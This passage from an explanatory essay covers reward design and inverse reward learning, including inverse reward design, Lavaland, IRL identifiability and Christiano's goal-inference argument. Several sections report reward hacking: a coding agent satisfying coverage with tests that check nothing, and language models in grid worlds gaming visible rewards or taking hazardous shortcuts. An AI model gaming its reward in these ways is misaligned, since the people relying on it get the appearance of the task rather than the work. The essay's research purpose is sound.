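With two possible proxies, Z(w) has two terms. A real designer chooses from infinitely many, and each term requires the robot to solve another planning problem. Sampling methods for Bayesian inference can usually skip an unknown constant because it is the same for every candidate and cancels, but Z(w) differs between candidates, so the robot can't ignore it. Statisticians call a posterior like this doubly intractable.

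Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z(w) in two ways. One method draws a limited number of random proxies, plans a path for each, and sums only the terms for those proxies. Each path depends on the proxy and not on the true weights, so the robot can reuse the paths for every candidate w. The team found that including the candidate itself among the proxies helped, which ensures that the sum contains a path that scores well under that candidate's weights.

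The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all paths in the training world:

Z(w) = (Σ exp(w·φ(path)))^β

This turns IRD into the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues used on taxi drivers. The robot works out what it would do in training if the proxy were its reward function, treats this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and runs IRL on those demonstrations. The more the robot trusts her as a designer, the higher β is. In the grass example, β = 2 gives two demonstrations that each multiply the odds by 7.4, which brings them to about 55 to 1. The exact formula gives the same answer in this small case.

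### Average or worst case

After training, the robot encounters a new map. It can take a six-square detour over dirt or a four-square shortcut through lava. The shortcut scores 2 points higher, not counting the lava's effect on the score.

| True weight on lava | Going round | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −6 | −7 |
| 0 | −6 | −4 |
| +3 | −6 | −1 |
| Average of the three | −6 | −4 |
| Worst of the three | −6 | −7 |

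A robot that maximises the average reward crosses the lava, as would a robot that took Alice's proxy literally. Averaging ignores how far the candidates disagree, so computing a posterior makes no difference here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the path whose lowest reward under any of those weights is highest, which leads it round the lava.

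The robot would also avoid the unfamiliar square if the square held gold worth +3 to Alice. It would have the same three candidate weights, so it would make the same choice and give up 5 points. The worst case also depends heavily on the lowest weight in the sample. If the robot added a weight of −100 to its list, it would refuse a shortcut that saved 90 points, however unlikely that weight was.

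Worst-case planning has a less obvious problem with the zero point of the reward. Adding the same amount to every option's reward doesn't change which options Alice prefers, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting the features in this way doesn't change the IRD posterior either. But it can reverse a worst-case choice. Suppose the robot scores everything relative to going round, so that going round is worth 0 under every candidate. Crossing is worth −1, +2 or +5, and because its worst case is −1, the robot goes round. If the robot instead scores everything relative to crossing, crossing is worth 0 and going round is worth +1, −2 or −5. The worst case for going round is now −5, so the robot drives into the lava, even though its beliefs haven't changed.

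Whichever option has the value 0 wins, unless another option beats it under every candidate. The robot therefore needs a deliberate reference point, and the team tried three:

- *The starting state.* The robot tends to stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain.
- *The average features of the behaviour in training.* When in doubt, the robot tries to do something similar to what the proxy produced there.
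- *The other paths available.* The robot looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

The training average worked best in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because their test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

They also compared taking the worst case over a whole path with taking it separately at each step. Suppose one candidate gives lava −3 and gravel +3, and another gives lava +3 and gravel −3. A path that crosses one square of each is worth 0 under both candidates, but the step-by-step method counts it as −6. The step-by-step method is more pessimistic, and was also much more robust in their tests. They suggest this is because only a limited number of candidates are sampled. To steer the robot away from several dangers, the step-by-step method needs at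 least one sampled candidate to penalise each danger, but these can be different candidates. The whole-path method needs a single candidate that penalises them all.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested these ideas on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava and compared it with the share for a robot that took the proxy literally.

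In the side-effect condition, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava, and the researchers picked proxies at random. Since lava never appeared in training, the proxy's weight on it was meaningless. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot had two sensors that each labelled squares as dirt, grass or target. Their labels always matched in training, so the proxy could rely on either sensor. On the test maps, one sensor labelled lava as a target and the other labelled it as grass. A robot that plans for the worst case heads for squares that both sensors label as a target, because it can't tell which sensor Alice's reward should depend on.

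The paper's charts show IRD doing better in both conditions. The method reduced both kinds of failure without any instructions about either.

These tests are easier than most real problems, because few real systems have a ready-made feature for a danger nobody expected. In a harder version, the robot saw each square only as 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these three known terrains, IRD did about as well as in the easier tests. Many linear functions of 50 numbers agree on dirt, grass and targets but differ on lava, so the robot could detect that its estimate for lava was unreliable.

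Both IRD and the literal robot did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort squares into the three known types and then rewarded the types. The classifier had to assign lava to one of those types, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square a target. IRD had difficulty because the proxy's behaviour now depended on the classifier's output, which was not a linear function of the 50 numbers. The IRD robot had to find linear rewards that reproduced this behaviour and also discover where those rewards were uncertain. Many practical systems are closer to this version, because their rewards are based on a trained network's output.

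The measure also considers only whether the robot enters lava. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score, so the charts don't show how much useful work the cautious robot gave up. No human designers took part, so Lavaland tests only the robot's reasoning under the assumption about designers, not whether that assumption is true.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their inference has to solve planning problems explicitly, which is slow in complex worlds. Their rewards are linear, and if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would come close to the true one. They also model the designer's errors as independent and random, whereas real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. To handle the pot of gold, they propose having the robot ask the designer, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops.

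### A separate objective for each environment

Designers usually revise a reward function after trying it in several environments, and find that fixing the behaviour in one breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets them write a separate proxy reward function for each environment and uses the IRD formula to combine the proxies.

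This works because the robot treats each proxy as evidence only through the behaviour it produces in its own environment. If Alice puts −4 on grass for a grassy map and leaves it at +2 for a map of bare rock, the two numbers don't conflict, because the +2 has no effect where there is no grass. The robot multiplies the probabilities of all the proxies, which assumes that she wrote each one independently, and then plans with the average of the posterior.

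In one study, 30 people set weights with sliders for five grid maps. In another, 60 people did so for a simulated robot arm that had to move past a person, a vase and a table. On average, writing separate objectives took 51.4% less time than writing a joint one. It also led to 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) in new environments. Participants found the separate method much easier.

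The grid study also tested IRD more directly. When Ratner and colleagues treated the single joint objective as evidence instead of taking it literally, it too performed better on new maps, though still not as well as the separate objectives. Because the proxies came from real people, this result supports the assumption about designers better than anything in Lavaland does.

Follow-up studies on grid maps found smaller average reductions, of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five on every map, people had to balance them all at once anyway, and with only two, the task was easy either way. The studies also found that people finish quickly on maps where many reward functions produce the right path, but their answers reveal little about the true reward. Maps where few reward functions work are harder to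 write for but led to lower regret later.

Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired path and asked them to reproduce it. This let the researchers measure regret, but it removed a large part of the real task, which is deciding what the robot should do.

### Objectives that conflict

Multiplying probabilities is safe only if the robot's model of each source is roughly right. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine that Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. Suppose a model of her words gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for toast, and a model of her choices gives 22,000 to 1 for cake. Multiplying the probabilities gives odds of 22 to 1 for cake. This result is unreliable because two accurate models would hardly ever give such strong odds for opposite conclusions, so at least one of them is probably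 wrong.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, looks for behaviour that compromises between two reward functions. It simulates a robot that follows one reward function on some runs and the other on the rest, then uses IRL to find a single reward function that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of candidates. They prove that, judged by the true reward, following any candidate is at least as good as following the worse of the two originals. The proof assumes that the robot plans with the same degree of randomness as the IRL model.

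The guarantee is weak if both original reward functions are bad. In a toy kitchen environment, one strongly favoured cake, the other toast, and both gave a small reward for pasta. The method turned the flour into dough, which keeps cake and toast possible but rules out pasta. A more cautious variant kept the flour in case both strong preferences were errors, but its caution means it learns less from what the two sources agree on.

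### Objectives under revision

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats every revision of a reward function as another piece of evidence. The system also proposes the next environment for the designer to look at, choosing the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In a simplified driving task, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' institution wrote rewards for a car merging into the left lane. The proposed environments led to fewer violations, such as collisions, than random environments or the most crowded ones. Crowding was a poor predictor of where a reward function would fail, and in one case the car crashed on a road with only two other cars.

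More recent methods also keep the written objective and correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a traffic system that maximises average speed, which could lead cars to block motorway on-ramps. Its method trains a policy on the proxy, and people compare the results with those of a reference policy. The method then changes the reward only where the proxy gave too much. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, help non-experts turn a task description into a list of measurable features. Their method keeps a region of possible weights and narrows it by asking about preferences, so it also avoids treating the first set of weights as final.

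### Prompts as proxies

Most people who give machines objectives now do so in ordinary language. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a prompt as a lossy projection of what the user intends. The prompt is the proxy and the intention is the true reward. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to maximise test coverage presumably wants software that works, but the agent can satisfy the request with tests that run every line and check nothing.

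Learned rewards have the same structure. A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of certain answers, which correspond to Alice's training maps. Its scores for very different answers may be as uninformative as her weight on lava. Automating reward design can also add another proxy. *RDA* (2026) defines reward design as finding a reward function for a given instruction, and scores the resulting behaviour by how well it matches that instruction. A policy that drives through lava may still score well if the instruction doesn't mention lava.

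To apply IRD to a prompt, an agent would need to know which situations the user had in mind, and users rarely list them. Some of this information is in the surrounding conversation or files. The writer can also state the purpose of an instruction, as OpenAI does in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec's preamble should help when it is unclear how to apply the rest of the document. OpenAI is asking readers to interpret a written objective by its aim, although this is guidance and doesn't involve calculating a posterior.

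Unlike Alice's robot, language models have read about lava, so their prior for something a prompt leaves out can be far better than three equally likely weights. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, offer some evidence on how well models infer an unstated purpose. They gave models from 2025 text versions of small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. The prompts described the grid and the available actions but not the goal.

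In a boat race, the designer wanted the boat to complete laps of the track, but the visible reward came from stepping on arrow tiles. One model collected the reward by stepping back and forth between two squares.

| Model in the boat race | Told to complete laps? | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Yes | 21.96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 48.42 |

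Stating the goal helped the Instruct model a great deal, but the Thinking model, which reasons at length before acting, did better without being told. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that capable models can infer the task from the layout. This failed in another world, where the Thinking model took a hazardous shortcut and earned 25.80 in visible reward but only 12.30 on the hidden score. On a shutdown test, it got a high hidden score because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect.

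In smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, further training on the visible reward raised that reward but did not improve the hidden score and sometimes lowered it. The models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

### How much a fixed objective would have to specify

A designer who learns about lava can add a penalty for it, but the robot can then meet another hazard that the designer hasn't penalised. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe without further corrections. They consider objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, and an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy perfectly. They define a catastrophe as an outcome much worse than an ignorant policy would achieve.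 A robot with random control settings falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot maximising a random objective might rearrange the world.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over environments. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what an unrelated objective would achieve, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing by p reflects the need for backup plans. If each outcome is possible in only one environment in a million, the proxy has to identify about a million safe outcomes to be reasonably sure of including one the agent can reach.

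Whether the minimum is prohibitive depends on the numbers. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, an unrelated objective would achieve about 0.001, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits and the minimum is 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach enormous totals for a coding agent by assuming that it takes terabytes to specify one outcome and that the proxy needs millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem doesn't establish either assumption. Its minimum also includes only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than a full description of one would take.

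The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. IRD's linear rewards assume nearly the opposite, since a single weight on lava applies to every map. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum would stay large if similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same environments. Human preferences probably lie between these extremes, and how well they generalise largely determines how long a safe specification must be.

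Limiting the agent's ability to optimise can make a poor proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, for any budget of bits, some combination of proxy and degree of optimisation beats the best ignorant policy. The proof doesn't give a way to find that combination, and a weaker agent also does less good.

An IRD agent that reinterprets the proxy once, by computing its posterior and then planning with the average weights, still maximises a fixed objective, so the theorem applies to it wherever the assumptions hold. But the theorem also assumes that the designer chooses the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest dropping this assumption so that the agent can keep learning what the designer wants while it acts. Alice's robot could then stop at the edge of the lava and send her a picture.

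## What behaviour cannot reveal even when people choose rationally

An agent that keeps learning while it acts will gather far more evidence than Alice's robot had, but no amount of evidence from choices will settle some questions about preferences. Suppose the record is complete and the person never makes a mistake. A driver has three routes to work and takes the scenic road every morning. The agent can conclude that neither of the other roads is better for the driver. It can't tell whether the scenic road is slightly better or much better, or which road the driver would take if a landslide closed the scenic one.

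Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why even perfect behaviour does not determine the reward function. Someone who values every outcome equally has no reason to prefer any behaviour, so a constant reward fits whatever the person does. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which choice is best. Reward functions that differ in other ways can also share the same best policy, as they do for the driver's second choice.

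Amin and Singh call the first two kinds of ambiguity representational and regard them as superficial. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as a price is the same whether it is given in dollars or cents. They call the third kind experimental, because watching the person in another environment can remove it. Once the landslide closes the scenic road, the driver has to take another road, which reveals their second choice.

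The constant reward is an awkward fit among the harmless cases, because it describes a person who cares about nothing rather than one who uses different units. No experiment can rule such a person out, since they might happen to behave exactly as the driver does. But an agent can safely ignore the possibility, because if the driver is indifferent, acting on the wrong guess does the driver no harm.

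A little noise in people's choices makes the record more informative. A driver who takes the scenic road on 60% of mornings, the fast road on 30% and the back roads on 10% reveals the full ranking of the three. Under the noisily rational rule, these frequencies also show how much more the driver values one road than another, in units that depend on β, and a constant reward now fits only a driver who picks at random. This leaves very little ambiguity for one-off choices, but much more remains when choices have later consequences.

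### Moving reward from one step to another

When an action affects what happens later, behaviour shows only the combined value of the action and everything that follows it. Suppose a commuter can drive straight from home to work or stop at a café on the way. Everything after the commuter arrives at work is worth 0, and γ is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% of its value. Here are three sets of rewards the commuter might have.

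| | Home to work | Home to café | Café to work | Total for the café route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 |
| Second | 5 | 11 | −6 | 11 − 0.9 × 6 = 5.6 |
| Third | 5 | −7 | 14 | −7 + 0.9 × 14 = 5.6 |

The second commuter loves getting to the café and hates the drive on to work, while the third dislikes going to the café but loves the drive afterwards. All three value the café route at 5.6 and the direct route at 5, so with β = 1 each of them stops at the café on about 65% of mornings.

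These rewards differ by *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The potential Φ can give each state any number. In the table, the café has a potential of 10 for the second commuter and −10 for the third, and the other states have a potential of 0. The second commuter gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 on entering the café and loses 10 on leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so discounting shrinks it to 9 and the two cancel.

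The same cancellation happens on any path. Starting from state s₀, shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, and the remainder shrinks towards 0 as the path gets longer, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every path from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, so comparisons between them don't change. If chance affects the next state, the same argument holds for expected values, and shaping adds γ times the next state's expected potential, minus the current state's potential. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all states have the same potential.

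Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much freedom this leaves. For a noisily rational person who looks ahead, with a known β, every reward over states and actions that fits the behaviour has the form

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

π(a|s) is the observed probability of taking action a in state s, P(s′|s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and v can be any function of the state. The formula comes from running the choice rule backwards. Under that rule, log π(a|s) equals β times the value of the action minus the value of the state, and the value of the action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The observer knows the left-hand side and can solve for the reward, but only after picking a value v(s) for each state, and the behaviour fits equally well whatever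 values the observer picks.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The four action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the record contains only 300 independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per state.

### When conditions change

The formula for r(s, a) contains the state-transition probabilities from when the agent was watching. If those probabilities change, the learned reward still contains the old ones.

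Suppose the café starts closing on half of all mornings. The commuter finds out only on the way and then drives on to work for no further reward. With the first set of rewards, setting out for the café is now worth 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 3.8, so driving straight to work is better. But an agent that has learned the second set calculates 11 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 6 = 8.3 and recommends the café. The 11 includes a bonus of 9 for reaching the café, which the agent counts even on mornings when the commuter never gets there.

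A reward that also depends on the next state could avoid this error by giving the bonus only on arrival. Setting out would then be worth 5.6 when the café is open and 2 when it is closed, which averages to the correct 3.8. But while the café was always open, the agent never saw a trip that set out for the café and ended at work, so the record doesn't show that such a trip is worth 2.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call this second kind of freedom "redistribution". The rewards for different next states can change in any way that preserves their average, and a transition that never happens can have any reward. Skalse and Abate then prove how much ambiguity remains under each of the three standard choice models.

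| Assumed choice model | How rewards that fit the same behaviour can differ | What the record settles in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | In any way that keeps the same actions best | The best policies |
| Noisy, but planning as if later choices will be perfect | By potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Noisy, and allowing for noise in later choices | By potential shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |

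The first row assumes that the record shows every action that ties for best. Even such a record rarely determines how the other policies rank, which is why the driver's second choice is hard to infer.

An agent that stays in the environment where it learned can plan with any reward function that fits the observed behaviour, but this isn't guaranteed to work in any other environment. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities change even slightly in a single state, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour perfectly will disagree about the new environment as much as two reward functions can. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, as long as the person's actions affect what happens next.

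They illustrate the result with a slippery grid. A walker who tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function might give +1 for each of these moves. Another might give −1 for moving right and +2 for each diagonal. Both average +1, and if the rewards for the other directions match in the same way, the walker behaves identically under both. When the floor dries, every attempt to go right succeeds, which earns +1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

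The data can't rule out the strange reward functions in these worst cases, but that doesn't make them plausible. In the café example, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.899 reverses the preferred route only if the café's potential is below about −596. The commuter would then lose more than 500 points of reward by going to the café and gain about 600 by leaving it. If all rewards must lie between −10 and 10, and only the café's potential is in doubt, every candidate reward function favours the café for any γ above 0.84.

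Skalse and Abate also point out that an algorithm that prefers simple reward functions can do well if the true ones are usually simple. But the knowledge that they are usually simple comes from the agent's prior, not from the record, as with Alice's robot and the lava.

This ambiguity weakens the usual argument for learning a reward function instead of copying a policy, which is that the reward function should work better in new conditions. The ambiguity is harmless in familiar conditions, where a copied policy would do just as well, but it matters in new ones. Robert Lucas described the same difficulty in economics in 1976. He argued that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour may not predict their new behaviour. Cao and colleagues cite this critique as a reason to look for the specific rewards people face instead of any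 rewards that fit their behaviour.

Some changes are safer than others. On a road map, each turn always leads to the same place. If the learned rewards belong to individual roads and the driver is noisily rational, closing a road only removes options, and shaping doesn't affect the comparison between those that remain. Opening a new road is riskier because the record contains no choices about it. The agent must assume that drivers will value length and scenery there as they do on other roads.

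### What more evidence can settle

The agent can also learn from the closures that misled it. Let d be the reward for driving straight to work, c the reward for driving to the café and w the reward for driving on from there. When the café was always open, the commuter chose it on 65% of mornings, so c + 0.9w − d = 0.6. When the café closes on half of all mornings and the commuter knows this, the commuter sets out for it on only 23% of mornings, so c + 0.45w − d = −1.2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.45w = 1.8, so w is 4, which is its value only in the first set of rewards.

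Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose two noisily rational people share a reward function but face different transition chances or discount the future at different rates. If their situations differ enough, their two policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant. This requires actions with effects varied enough for the equations to have only one solution. The café example has too few choices to meet this condition in full, since adding the same amount to both options at home would still leave behaviour unchanged. The equations may also have no solution, in which case the agent would know that one of its assumptions is false.

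Two situations that barely differ give poor estimates. If the café closed on only one morning in twenty, the subtraction would leave 0.045w = 0.18. An error of 0.1 in the difference between the two log-odds would then change the estimate of w by more than 2.

Observing someone under a deadline can substitute for observing them in a second environment. Someone with an hour left in a city has fewer later consequences to consider than someone with a whole day, so an observer can compare their choices at different times to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices can identify the reward function up to a constant if the function stays the same over time and the observer knows the value of each final state. The person must also be able to reach every state, in enough different patterns.

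An agent that can choose the tasks needs only a few to learn a person's rewards. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the agent sets each task by adding a bonus of its choosing to the person's own reward for each state. In every state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth 0. If the person stays when the bonus is −0.5, the state must be worth at least 0.5 to them, and the agent can try −0.75 next. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find them all to within 0.01, however many states there are. Because the bonuses have known units, they also reveal the scale of the rewards. Amin and Singh's earlier method cannot determine that scale because it changes only the environment.

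This is closer to questioning people than to watching them. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, a psychologist can rebuild a maze for a mouse, but an agent can seldom rearrange someone's life to learn what they value. Both papers also assume that the reward depends only on the state, which rules out most potential-based shaping from the start. They further assume that the person's own rewards stay the same from one task to the next.

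Amin and colleagues also consider a setting where the agent can't choose its tasks. The agent acts, and the person gives a demonstration only if the result is noticeably worse than what they would have done. The total number of such mistakes has an upper limit, which grows a little faster than the square of the number of states. In the worst case, every algorithm's mistakes grow at least in proportion to the number of states. The upper limit holds even if the agent never identifies the reward function. For example, if the same task comes up every day, the agent learns nothing more after the first demonstration, but it can copy that demonstration, so the remaining ambiguity does no harm until the task changes.

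### Beliefs and patience

So far we have assumed the agent knows what the commuter expects to happen and how heavily they discount the future. It can't learn either from one record of choices. Cao and colleagues' formula works for any discount factor below 1 and any transition probabilities, so whatever the agent assumes about the commuter's beliefs and patience, some reward function will fit the recorded choices.

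Suppose another commuter sets out for the café on 23% of mornings, and the agent knows that c is 2 and d is 5. From these choices, the agent can infer only that the product of γ, w and the commuter's estimate of the chance that the café is open equals 1.8, and at least three explanations fit that result.

| Believed chance that the café is open | Discount factor γ | Reward w for driving on from the café |
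|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 4 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.45 | 4 |

If the café is open every day, the agent could help the first commuter just by telling them. The second already knows this and gets less from the café route. The third is impatient, and the agent would have to decide whether to respect that impatience or treat it as a mistake.

Economists have a matching result for dynamic discrete choice. Rust showed in the 1990s that choices alone do not separately identify beliefs, discounting and rewards. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar found that even when beliefs, the discount factor and the distribution of taste shocks are fixed in advance, the analyst must also fix the reward of one option in every state, which corresponds to the one unknown per state in the formula above. Rawat and Rust consider identification a foundational problem in both economics and machine learning.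 In practice, economists often set the discount factor themselves and assume that people's beliefs match the observed frequencies.

A wrong assumption about beliefs can also make evidence from a second environment misleading. Suppose the café starts closing on half of all mornings and the first commuter hasn't noticed, so they still set out for it 65% of the time. An agent that assumes they know will conclude that c + 0.9w − d and c + 0.45w − d both equal 0.6. This requires w to be 0, so the agent will infer that the commuter gets nothing from the drive on to work.

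In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study the reverse problem, in which the observer can see the rewards but not the decision-maker's beliefs. They write about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to anyone who maximises expected reward according to some causal model of the world. They ask which decisions an observer can rule out in conditions the decision-maker hasn't faced.

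In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned correctly how often each one works. Among the 40% of patients who have a certain blood pressure, treatment B always works and treatment A works half the time. Then a second drug gives every patient that blood pressure. B's advantage among the original 40% adds 0.2 to its overall success rate relative to A's. The record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment after the drug changed their blood pressure, so their contribution to the difference could be anything from −0.6 to +0.6. The AI might therefore believe that B is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

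If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure and the success rates had been the same, B's advantage would lie between 0.35 and 0.55, and the observer could rule out A. Predictions are generally safer when the new conditions were common in the old data. Evidence from more environments can also narrow the range.

The range widens if the observer is also unsure of the rewards. Suppose the AI's idea of a successful treatment agrees with the observer's in at least 90% of the cases that the observer counts as successes. B's advantage in the original example could then be anything from −0.64 to 0.82. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out no decision if the AI learns only that something about patients' blood pressure has changed and the observer doesn't know how the AI will interpret the change.

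## Why a complete record would not separate preferences from mistakes

The commuter who stops at the café made either no mistakes or random ones that followed a known formula, so an agent that watched the commuter in enough different situations could learn most of what they want. Real people also make mistakes in patterns that no agent knows in advance, so an agent could have a complete record of someone's behaviour and still not know what they want.

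### A table of everything a person would do

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines an agent with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what one person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The agent must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because it leaves out every difficulty with data and computation, but he considers it far from solved.

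The table covers every environment, so it shows what the commuter would do if the café closed or the road flooded. It also contains everything the commuter would say, including their answer to any question about what they want.

Suppose the table shows that someone picks cake over fruit at lunch every day, and an agent has to order their lunch. If the agent only has to do as well as the person, it can copy the table and order cake. To do better, it has to depart from the table somewhere, so it needs to identify which of the person's choices were mistakes.

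Christiano argues that even a perfectly accurate model of a person leads only to imitation. To go beyond imitation, an agent needs a model of the person's mistakes, which identifies what to discard and, by implication, what to keep. In his words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that can't help in choosing an error model, since the agent can already predict everything the person does.

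A crude error model is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, where people are roughly rational, but Christiano doubts it would be enough for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes shaped by evolution, and Christiano suspects, without proof, that describing how people depart from rationality is about as hard as describing all of their behaviour. Christiano allows that cognitive scientists might one day find the answer, but thinks they are more likely to find that the question wasn't well defined.

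### Ten million choices

The nearest thing to Christiano's table so far is Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each experiment in ordinary language and trained the model to predict only the words that recorded participants' responses.

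Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choices made by people outside its training data, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had built for each task. It did better than those models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in some experiments it was not trained on, including one with three slot machines when the closest training examples had two.

In one kind of experiment in Psych-101, people choose between two lotteries. In the example that Binz and colleagues print, lottery N gives 4 points with a probability of 80% and lottery U gives 3 points for certain. The participant chooses U, although N gives 3.2 points on average. They may like certainty enough to give up an average of 0.2 points for it, or they may have misjudged the odds. Centaur could predict the choice perfectly without separating these explanations, but an agent choosing lotteries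 for the participant would need to tell them apart.

Many of these experiments avoid the question by giving people a goal. The instructions for the slot machines, for example, set the goal of winning the most points. Experimenters can then count mistakes because they supplied the reward function, but no one supplies a reward function for everyday choices such as what to eat for lunch.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve an explanation of how people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. The first explanation came from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which proposed that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and this rule missed, and replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which fitted about as well as Centaur did. Even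 the improved version describes only how people choose, so it doesn't show whether someone who counts ratings, and so overrules the best expert, is making a mistake.

Critics doubt that Centaur is a good model of how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it could learn nearly any regular pattern, including ones that no serious theory of the mind allows, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, deleted the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur did best. It predicted less well but still beat the psychologists' models on all four, and on two of them it did so even when given only the sequence of past choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise suggests that hidden regularities in the dataset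 may account for part of Centaur's success.

A model can predict most of a person's choices without adapting as the person does. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task with two slot machines, where the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. People switch machines only once, so a model that just repeats the person's previous choice predicts most of their choices correctly. When that model plays by itself, it never adapts. Centaur adapted only weakly when it played by itself, and in some runs it chose the same machine throughout. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur behaves much like people when it plays alone in a related task. Namazova and colleagues tested that task too and found that Centaur did not show the main effect the task was designed to measure. The two teams used different measures, so both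 results may be right.

Predicting that the cake eater will choose the same as yesterday is almost always correct, but it gives no information about why they eat cake. Better data would fix many of Centaur's faults, including its bias towards participants from rich Western countries. Christiano's table has none of these faults, yet an agent using it would still be unsure what to order.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

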